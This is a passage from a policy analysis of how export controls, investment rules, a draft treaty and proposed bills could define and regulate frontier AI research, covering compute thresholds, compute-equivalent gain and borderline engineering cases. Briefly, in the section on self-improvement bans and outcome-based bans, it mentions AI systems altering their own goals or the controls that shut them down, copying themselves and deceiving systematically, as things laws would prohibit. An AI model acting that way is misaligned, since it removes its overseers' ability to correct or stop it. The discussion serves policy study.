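The weight control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* quotes the new entry, 4E091, as covering the "parameters" (weights) of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". The licence requirement applied worldwide, but an exception let developers send weights without a licence to companies in Britain and certain other allied countries, if the companies were headquartered in the United States or one of those countries.

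The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that model designs and supporting code are often either public or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. It therefore controlled the finished weights and the chips needed to train new ones.

This entry was sensible for stopping theft and diversion, but it did not cover the research. A laboratory would have needed a licence to send its finished model to a Brazilian company, but not to send the complete training recipe. The recipe might be more valuable than the model to a company that already had enough chips.

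The control covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved. That is a clever way to keep a threshold up to date, although it assumes that a capability is no longer worth controlling once anyone can download it.

Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't formally remove the weight entry until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved some of them to another part of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) describe BIS guidance confirming that exports of certain advanced chips to companies headquartered in China still needed a licence. When a regulator abandons a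 definition, it should promptly state what replaces it.

### Investment in Chinese developers

The Treasury's outbound investment rule restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain technologies. It bans investment in a company developing an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Above 10^23 operations, an investor must notify the Treasury. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would require notification, but its compute alone would not trigger the ban.

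Large models are covered whatever their purpose, but smaller ones can be covered because of their purpose. The ban applies at any amount of compute if the system is exclusively for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or if its developer intends it for such a use. Systems intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots require notification.

The rule defines "develop" much as export law does, but it counts designing or substantively modifying a system among the stages before serial production. When the Treasury proposed the rule in 2024, it said it did not intend to cover companies that only customise or fine-tune somebody else's model for their own internal, non-commercial use, unless that use was a sensitive one, such as surveillance.

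A Chinese hospital that adapted a model for its own doctors would therefore be outside the rule. A Chinese version of the hospital software firm sells its product, so to stay outside the rule it would have to argue that its fine-tuning was not a substantive modification. The firm's own training takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, far below the lowest threshold, but the 70-billion-parameter model it builds on took 6.3 × 10^24. Whether the rule covers the firm may depend on how "substantive" is interpreted, a problem similar to that of "significantly" in Brundage and colleagues' definition of a developer.

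Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in December 2025 and told the Treasury to write new regulations within 450 days. The existing thresholds apply until new ones replace them.

### Renting chips abroad

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced American chip could legally rent time on one in another country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

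The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking.

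"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, so about 760 of these chips exceed the threshold.

TPP measures speed, while the thresholds in most AI laws measure total operations. Twelve million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. Running continuously for a year at 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years. The limit therefore hinders training the largest models, but the same chips could train V3 in about four months.

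The threshold hardly restricts small experiments. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens at the threshold speed would take less than seven minutes, so a laboratory just under it could run more than 200 such experiments a day.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the count adds up access across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. A company might therefore rent 700 H200s from each of five unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at all of them. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for one large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly, but separate experiments don't need to exchange data like this.

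The rule also requires a licence when a data centre that bought chips for local customers later provides too much of the chips' capacity to a Chinese company. Centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked centres to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January.

BIS says the rule will make it harder for companies in these countries to train advanced models, but the licence requirement doesn't depend on training. A Chinese company that uses the chips only to answer customers' questions also counts towards the limit. The one exemption based on the type of work is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the access must be exclusively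 for that purpose, and reporting duties apply. A shop that also trained a language model on the same chips would lose the exemption.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American company and a Malaysian company could therefore do identical research in the same building, and only chips for the Malaysian company would need a licence.

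### Thresholds that computers overtook

In the 1990s the equivalent of TPP was a count of millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, a computer for civilian use in countries such as China and Russia needed an export licence if it exceeded 7,000. The government raised the threshold to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The threshold therefore rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Meanwhile, Apple advertised a desktop computer as powerful enough to fall under the controls.

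A 1997 law made this worse by delaying some increases in the performance threshold until 180 days after the president reported them to Congress. If computers improved as fast as the threshold rose, they became about 30% faster during that wait. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

For some of its rules, BIS now defines a supercomputer as a machine that reaches 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 in single precision (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet, enough for about 400 racks without gaps. The volume limit keeps scattered computers from counting as one machine, but a builder could also avoid the definition by spreading the racks out. The speed threshold is also outdated, since about 3,000 H200s reach it and the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips.

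Companies also design products to fit a threshold. The chip controls of October 2022 depended on both a chip's processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold a version for China, the H800, with a lower exchange rate, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. BIS changed the parameters a year after introducing the controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS also required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the threshold and exempted chips for consumer products.

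The notification band is worth copying. An AI regulator could ask projects slightly below its threshold for a short notice, which would show whether companies were clustering there.

A government can also change a rule's effect without changing its numerical threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Companies still needed a licence, but they had a better chance of getting one.

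### The list of emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on 14 categories of technology. The technologies it suggested under AI included neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision and natural language processing.

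These are names of whole fields, so a control on natural language processing would have covered spam filters, translation services and the first large language models. Companies and universities warned against broad definitions, and BIS moved towards narrow ones.

The best-known AI control to come out of this process, in January 2020, covered software for analysing satellite and aerial images. It applied only to software that let users mark examples of an object through a graphical interface, adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train a neural network on them, and use the network to find more such objects. An engineer could tell fairly easily whether a program met this description, but could also avoid the control by removing the interface.

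The control was precise because it described a product. Finding vehicles in satellite images is applied work, however sensitive. Officials started with a list that included reinforcement learning and natural language processing, but they did not produce a definition of research that makes general-purpose models more capable. They may not have needed one in 2020, but their experience suggests that asking experts to list important AI techniques will not produce one either.

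### What a domestic regulator could borrow

End-use tests should carry over well. A domestic law could require cloud companies to report customers they know are using large amounts of computing for general-capability R&D. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* had a version of this. It treated helping certain foreign customers train a model covered by the weight control as a "red flag", a warning sign that a supplier should investigate. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it often can't tell what the research is about, so the duty would work better for large training runs than for small experiments.

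Another useful rule is that a company can use certain exclusions from the definition of "specially designed" only if it has documents from the time the item was developed, such as design concepts, marketing plans or contracts. A regulator could likewise require an AI laboratory that described a project as a coding tool to produce the plans it wrote when the project began. Those plans could also be misleading, but researchers need accurate plans to work from, so keeping false ones would be inconvenient.

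Exporters normally classify their own items, but can ask BIS for a formal classification if they are unsure. The regulations give BIS 14 days to answer, or 30 days for a broader advisory opinion, although answers can take longer. Self-classification worked badly under New York's earlier AI rule, but exporters have a strong reason to ask because violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. An AI regulator with weaker penalties would probably have to make some requests compulsory. It should also give its rulings an expiry date, since BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing shaped policy for almost 18 years while the industry changed greatly.

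A domestic law couldn't reuse the licence requirement itself, which depends on an item leaving the country or reaching a foreign person. If a Californian laboratory with only American staff invents a method and tests it on its own chips, it exports nothing, however capable its next model becomes. Such a law would need another trigger, such as the start of a project or the use of a certain amount of computing, and a definition of the research that doesn't depend on a listed product.

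## Judging the research itself: novelty and general capability

A definition that doesn't depend on a listed product has to describe the research itself, which makes it a content test. The most detailed attempt at one so far is Article VIII of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

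### Article VIII of the MIRI treaty

The treaty mainly limits training compute. According to MIRI's *Summary* from May 2026, countries would have to monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit any above 10^24. Better methods would gradually make those limits ineffective, so the treaty restricts research too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in the full report on the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, which roughly matches the eight-month halving time cited earlier. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty starts would take less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without any monitoring. A December 2025 post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that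 the compute needed to catch up with an existing ability might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, the drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take less than 14 months.

There are two versions of Article VIII. The one on the If Anyone Builds It website, for a 2025 book on superintelligence, lists five categories of "restricted research". The one in the full report lists four, two of which are narrower than on the website.

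| Subject | Book website | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Improvements to the methods behind frontier models that raise capability or efficiency | Improvements that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing it needs |
| Decentralised training | Methods for scattered or consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that evade the compute limits |
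| Other kinds of AI | All research into approaches beyond machine learning | No separate category, but covered if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Chip manufacture | Advances in making AI chips or their parts | The same |
| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |
| Narrow applications | No stated exemption | Allowed and encouraged, unless they advance general cognitive abilities |

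Several of these categories serve more to protect the compute limits than to describe frontier research. Inspectors can count chips in a few large data centres, but they would struggle if developers could train on scattered home computers or on chips that needed much less electricity. The row on training methods comes closest to describing general-capability R&D.

*Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It website also defines the methods it covers. It includes network designs, data curation, data generation and training algorithms, among others, and excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. A laboratory could therefore make its agents much better by improving the software around the model, and that work would not be restricted. The notes in the full report seem to conflict with this, since they would extend the ban to advances in the algorithms used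 at inference.

Restricted research can be either controlled or banned. Controlled research may continue, but the government has to monitor it and open it to review by an international office called the Research Controls division. No country may conduct banned research or allow anyone else to. Countries also may not fund, host, teach or publish it. This is the opposite of American export law, which leaves published research alone, and in the United States it would invite a challenge under the First Amendment. (The MIRI Technical Governance Team has a separate paper on such litigation risks.)

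The Research Controls division decides which activities are controlled and which are banned. It can also revise the definition of restricted research as conditions change or when researchers, organisations or governments ask. Each member country sends a representative. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, can veto the revisions.

This makes the treaty easy to update. But researchers would often be unable to tell from Article VIII whether a project was lawful, and would have to ask the division. Article VIII is therefore closer to a procedure for producing a definition than to a finished definition. Its drafters admit that the details are unsettled. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the treaty as its example and sets out 28 ways to check compliance, but leaves open which research a government should restrict.

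An earlier treaty draft, which would cap training compute worldwide, has a simpler definition. It describes an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, designs or techniques that makes AI more capable or reduces the computing, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI. That is very close to general-capability R&D. However, no article of the draft restricts algorithmic improvements or even requires anyone to report them. Instead, the draft would have countries review the compute cap at least once a year.

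Reviewing the cap spares officials from judging research, but they would have to lower it repeatedly. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. That much computing costs around $17,000 at the chip prices used earlier, so the cap would eventually cover small firms and university groups that weren't doing frontier research.

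### Why novelty is a poor criterion

Officials could instead ask whether a method is new. MIRI's plans for enforcing the treaty partly rely on this test. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and Scher describes software that would read a laboratory's code and flag any novel training algorithm. This is reasonable under a nearly complete ban, because an unfamiliar method is evidence that somebody did prohibited research. But most rules would allow most research, and under those rules novelty is a poor guide to what matters.

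Much of AI's progress has come from doing more of what developers already knew how to do. OpenAI's GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same design. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude in about a decade, while better methods contributed a little over four. Even some of the better methods hardly look like inventions. Around 2022, developers learned that their models were too large for the amount of training data and changed the proportions. A reviewer looking for a new algorithm would have found only different settings, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023.

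The importance of a new idea can also take years to show. When researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, they presented it mainly as a better network for translation. Training their larger model took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips over three and a half days. A reviewer would probably have classified the research as applied work on translation, but the transformer became the basis of nearly every general-purpose model.

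Readers of the MIRI treaty suggested restricting a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and find that it worked well there. This test would have had a fair chance of catching the transformer, because its inventors had already shown that it could analyse the grammar of English sentences. But engineers design most components of neural networks to work in many fields, so the test would catch a great many of them too.

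Most new methods fail. Scher notes that, by practitioners' accounts, many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones. If five of every hundred new methods survived, a regulator who flagged all hundred would flag 95 that failed. Ignoring the smallest experiments wouldn't fix this, because it could also exclude methods that succeed. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than roughly 10^21 FLOP.

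It is also unclear whose knowledge should determine whether a method is new. If a laboratory independently works out a rival's secret method, the method is not new to the rival, but the laboratory's next model will improve as much as if no one had found it before.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A regulator could measure how much a method helps, whether or not it is new. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to get the same improvement without the method.

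Suppose the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, and the new method needs only C / f to reach the same level. The gain is f, which Gundlach and colleagues write as f(C) because it may depend on how much compute the developer uses.

To measure the gain, they took a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training.

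For example, suppose a one-billion-parameter model reaches a certain loss after 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP with the old method and after 8 × 10^19 with the new one, a gain of 1.5. If the gain were the same at every scale, the developer of the earlier 400-billion-parameter model could match that model with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9.6 × 10^25. Or it could use the full 9.6 × 10^25 and train a model as capable as one that took 1.44 × 10^26 with the old method. Its training compute would stay below the American threshold, even though the old method would have needed well over that amount to reach the same ability.

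This measure is attractive for a regulator because it puts both halves of general-capability R&D, more capable models and cheaper ones, on a single scale. A laboratory can also estimate it from small experiments before committing to a large run. A rule could, for example, require a report on any method with a gain above 1.5.

Setting that number would be difficult because most useful changes are small. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Six changes of 1.2-fold each would give about a threefold gain if their effects multiplied (1.2^6 ≈ 3), which is a year of progress at the rate MIRI worries about. But a 1.2-fold gain would not seem dramatic on its own, so the narrower version of Article VIII might allow all six.

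In practice, separately measured gains don't simply multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. The product of the separate gains implied that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but with all the changes together it was only 7.9 times as efficient. A regulator who multiplied the gains a laboratory reported for each method could overstate its progress nearly threefold.

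The more serious problem is that some gains grow with scale. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a more demanding level, it needed 29 times as much, and at the amounts of compute used in 2017 the transformer's gain was about 77-fold. By contrast, researchers' improvements to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

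Suppose a new method has a gain of 1.2 at 10^19 FLOP, and the gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 FLOP the gain is 1.2 × 1.5^7, or about 20. A rule that required reports of gains above 1.5 would miss this method in a small experiment. If the gain started at 0.5, the method would look harmful in the small experiment but have a gain of about 8.5 at the frontier. These numbers are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may exist, and that researchers may not recognise them without using a lot of compute.

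A regulator could partly deal with this by asking for measurements at three or four model sizes and extrapolating from the trend. In their scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and their estimates for 2023 involve far more compute than those experiments used. They acknowledge that the exact figures could be sensitive to how they measured the LSTM's improvement with size.

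The result also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer, so by the second measure there seems to be no progress. A rule would have to name the reference method and update it occasionally.

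Even with a fixed reference, companies could influence the measured gain through how carefully they tune the old method. Researchers long thought that the optimiser SGD was much worse than the more popular Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Researchers who want a new method to look good have little reason to tune the old one carefully, but a laboratory that wanted to avoid a reporting duty would tune it extremely well to shrink the gain. An outside evaluator could repeat the comparison on small models at fairly low cost, but probably not on large ones.

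Validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, also misses some kinds of progress. Gundlach and colleagues list changes that make training more stable or save time without saving operations, and fine-tuning methods that make a model more useful without making pre-training more efficient. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A regulator who looked only at validation loss could have missed much of that gain.

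### Correlation with general capability

A regulator can also check whether what a project is trying to improve is really general capability under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Safetywashing*, to test whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is.

They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best captured the differences between models. A model's general-capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled benchmark scores. These scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored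 −7.56.

They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For n models with no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in general capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on the safety benchmark. Then S is 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

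Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Two popular tests of "alignment", meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated about as strongly with general capability. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by AI models, had a correlation of 78.7%, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had 62.1%. The correlations with training compute were almost the same. A laboratory could therefore raise its alignment scores by training a larger model.

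This is a problem for any content test that relies on written descriptions. Ren and colleagues collected plausible arguments for and against treating alignment as separate from capability, and concluded that such arguments are an unreliable guide. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. If specialists can't tell from a description whether a project is general-capability R&D, an official reading a project plan probably can't either.

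But a regulator can't judge a project by this correlation alone, because it describes only the benchmark. The hospital software firm might test its model on a set of discharge letters. More capable models probably write better letters, so the correlation could be high, which would make the firm look like a frontier laboratory.

Measuring the general-capability score before and after the work would be more informative. If fine-tuning improved the letters but left the general score unchanged, the work was applied. If a new reinforcement-learning method also raised the general score, the work was probably general-capability R&D, whatever the laboratory called it. The regulator would learn this only after the experiment, but often before the large training run.

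Before-and-after measurement also has a large gap, because it would miss research that makes the same ability cheaper. If a method halves the cost of training and the developer keeps the savings, the general score doesn't change. Measuring the compute-equivalent gain would detect the improvement. Leading models now get nearly everything right on several of the 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, so a regulator would have to keep replacing benchmarks, and every replacement would change the scale slightly.

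### Bans on self-improving AI

Some legislators would avoid these measurements by defining the work according to its aim or what the AI does. Ball's draft statute, for example, uses the "express or foreseeable aim" of the research. Several newer bills single out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

Representative Ro Khanna of California announced the Human Control Over AI Act in September 2026. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill, which would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that, without human involvement, alter their own basic goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. The ban would lift only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would also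 license the training and deployment of models. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties.

The part about shutdown controls is fairly clear, since an investigator could look for the change in a system's logs, but the part about self-improvement is much less clear. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process that produces further improvements. He asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, the software that prepares data and runs the training, and whether it would cover an agent that also runs the experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear answer, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. Lorica is openly cautious about new regulation, but his question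 is a good one for supporters of a ban too.

Suppose the agent makes the pipeline 20% more efficient, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2. If a human engineer had made the same change, nobody would have called it self-improvement. The developer then uses the new pipeline to train a better model, which improves the pipeline again. If the later improvements are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 1.46. If they are 40% and 80%, the total passes 3 in the third round. AI has contributed to its successor in both cases, but only the second looks like the runaway process that Khanna fears. The first round is identical in both, so nobody could tell them apart at that point, which is when a ban would have to apply.

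Human involvement isn't a reliable test either. In most laboratories a person still approves the agent's changes. If that approval exempted a project from the ban, a company could comply by having an engineer click a button. If it didn't, the ban might cover every team that uses a coding assistant to train general-purpose models.

The agency could answer Lorica's objection by writing detailed rules and deciding hard cases, so the statute needn't settle all this. That is a reasonable way to handle a changing technology. But Khanna's ban would start before the agency had written its rules, so the most severe restriction would apply when the definition was vaguest.

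The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would limit recursive self-improvement rather than ban it completely. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest laboratories devote to this work, and a state office would adjust the cap every quarter. State senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill, said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest. They would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures. According to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

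A cap allows some self-improvement, so a single doubtful project matters less, but somebody still has to classify the computing. Suppose a laboratory uses 50% of its computing for experiments, 30% for training its next model and 20% for serving customers. If AI agents designed half of the experiments, the share for self-improvement is 25%. If the training run also counts, because an agent wrote some of its code, the share is 55%. Under a 40% cap, whether the laboratory complies depends on how the training run is classified.

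The same bill would also make laboratories wait before using a new model internally to train others, which may be an easier rule to apply. An inspector can check when a laboratory first gave a model access to its training systems, even if nobody agrees on what recursion means. Lorica likewise finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a laboratory uses an internal model to develop its successor, although he doubts that the laboratory's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public use first, because ordinary users may never reveal the risks of giving a model a laboratory's research tools.

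The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, would only track self-improving AI. Congressman Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Representative Pat Harrigan, who co-leads the bill, said it would let NIST, the federal standards agency, follow AI's self-improvement abilities as they develop. A loose definition does little harm in a law that only monitors the technology, and the measurements might help legislators write a better definition later.

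### Bans defined by outcome

Other proposals define the AI they would ban by the catastrophe it could cause. Some campaigners would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but they define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), by a technology lawyer, argues that this definition is useless in law because nobody could prove the offence until it was too late to enforce the ban.

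The lawyer points to arms control, where rules apply to measurable steps on the way to a weapon. Nuclear safeguards, for example, use amounts such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. For AI, the lawyer's illustrations include a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically. The lawyer argues that penalties should apply whatever the company intended. Otherwise, the lawyer expects companies to treat a ban the way multinationals treat tax law, staying just within the wording while defeating most of its purpose.

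An earlier essay, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), asks whether an imprecise definition is a problem, since ordinary law is full of imprecise terms and courts manage. A lawyer answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but perhaps not a mistake about AGI. That risk could also be a reason for a legislature to prefer a broad, imprecise ban to a precise one that misses the dangerous case.

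Several readers replied to the lawyer along those lines. One compared the proposal with the former US ban on assault weapons, which listed models and features in detail. The reader thought the ban did little to reduce gun violence because those features had little to do with how dangerous a rifle was, and preferred a list of forbidden activities plus a rule against any new route to superintelligence. The lawyer replied that a company's legal department receives the written text, and its job is to find a way around it. Another reader suggested starting with a definition that is clearly too broad and narrowing it as knowledge improves.

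Another objection was that most proposals for a ban already use limits on computing or chips. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and said it applied mainly to how campaigners talk.

The lawyer is right that a court can't enforce a ban that takes effect only after a disaster. But the better drafts refer to a system's ability to cause one, as half of the Sanders-Casar definition does. That ability could in principle be discovered before a disaster, but evaluators can't safely test it directly. The lawyer's list of abilities would help with finished models but less with research, because evaluators can look for self-copying or deception only once a model exists, and neither has a simple unit of measurement.

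MIRI's treaty tries to get around this with a legal presumption. *If Anyone Builds It* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But the treaty presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the training limits is aiming at superintelligence, so a prosecutor would only have to prove the size of the training run. The presumption doesn't cover small experiments, which stay far below those limits, so officials would still have to decide what that research was about.

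## Borderline work: infrastructure, fine-tuning, safety research and narrow models

Many projects, such as the hospital software firm's letter-writing tool, will be easy for officials to classify by subject. But sensible people using the same definition can disagree about faster training software, a coding assistant or a safety technique.

Below, the compute test is the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP unless stated otherwise. The spending tests are those in Ball's draft and the FRONTIER Act. The content test is whether the work is general-capability R&D.

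### A faster kernel for Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then modify the best versions further. Google used it on a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers), and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide each multiplication into pieces. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

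These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. In the earlier example of 30,000 chips running for 93 days, a 1% cut saves about 22 hours, or $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. A 1% cut is small, but 69 of them in succession would halve the training time.

A compute test can't detect any of this. The model still takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train, but the chips finish them sooner because they run at 40.4% of their top speed instead of 40%. If the compute-equivalent gain compares only operations, it is exactly 1. To detect the improvement, a regulator would have to count chip-hours or money.

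Google's AI budget is so large that the spending tests would cover the company even without counting the pay of the engineers who worked on the kernel. At a company close to the spending threshold, the pay of engineers doing similar work would probably count under the FRONTIER Act as a cost of AI development. It might also count under Ball's draft, since cheaper training of a general model is a foreseeable result of their work.

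The content test puts the kernel in two categories. It is infrastructure work because it is software that AI runs on, and it is also general-capability R&D because it reduces the computing needed for general ability. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7% of computing capacity. That might free more computing than the kernel did, but few people would call it frontier research, because it helps email and web search as well as Gemini.

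Other companies do very similar engineering for different purposes. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels for the company's recommendation models, among others. In one case study, most of its kernels ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as before, and development took hours instead of weeks. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to customers and says the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of its own models.

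A rule based only on percentage gains would flag Klarna and miss Google, because Klarna's gain is much larger than Gemini's in percentage terms. But if Klarna's training run took 10^22 FLOP, doubling its speed would save only the chip time needed for 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Saving 1% of the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP run would save about 190 times as much.

### DeepSeek's published software

In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published five sets of code that it used to train and serve its models. Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) lists them as FlashMLA, DeepEP, DeepGEMM, a set of parallelism strategies and the Fire-Flyer File System.

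The file system is the easiest to classify. It looks like infrastructure because almost any company with a large AI cluster could use such a system. It loads training data, saves copies of a model during training, and stores intermediate results so that a model answering a user doesn't have to process the same text twice. According to DeepSeek (2025), it reads 6.6 tebibytes a second on a cluster of 180 machines.

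DeepGEMM is harder to classify. It multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as the more usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H200 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who used 8-bit numbers throughout could in principle cut the 93-day run to about 47 days. Real savings are smaller because some steps need greater precision. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8 bits, so the technique had already helped to train a general model at scale.

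A threshold of 10^26 operations counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, so moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training would not change the count. DeepSeek's V3 was far below that threshold anyway. A content test should probably class DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library for 8-bit matrix multiplication, as general-capability R&D, because it can make large general models much cheaper to train. The objection is that it also makes them cheaper to run, which helps a hospital that hosts a model for its doctors.

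Publication also affects who benefits. DeepSeek's release could save a smaller developer months of engineering, but a leading laboratory may already have had equally good code and gained little. Google's kernel mainly helped Google. The kernel may matter more if the regulator is concerned with how quickly the most capable models improve, but DeepSeek's release matters more if the concern is how many developers can build a capable model.

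### Proofs about matrix multiplication

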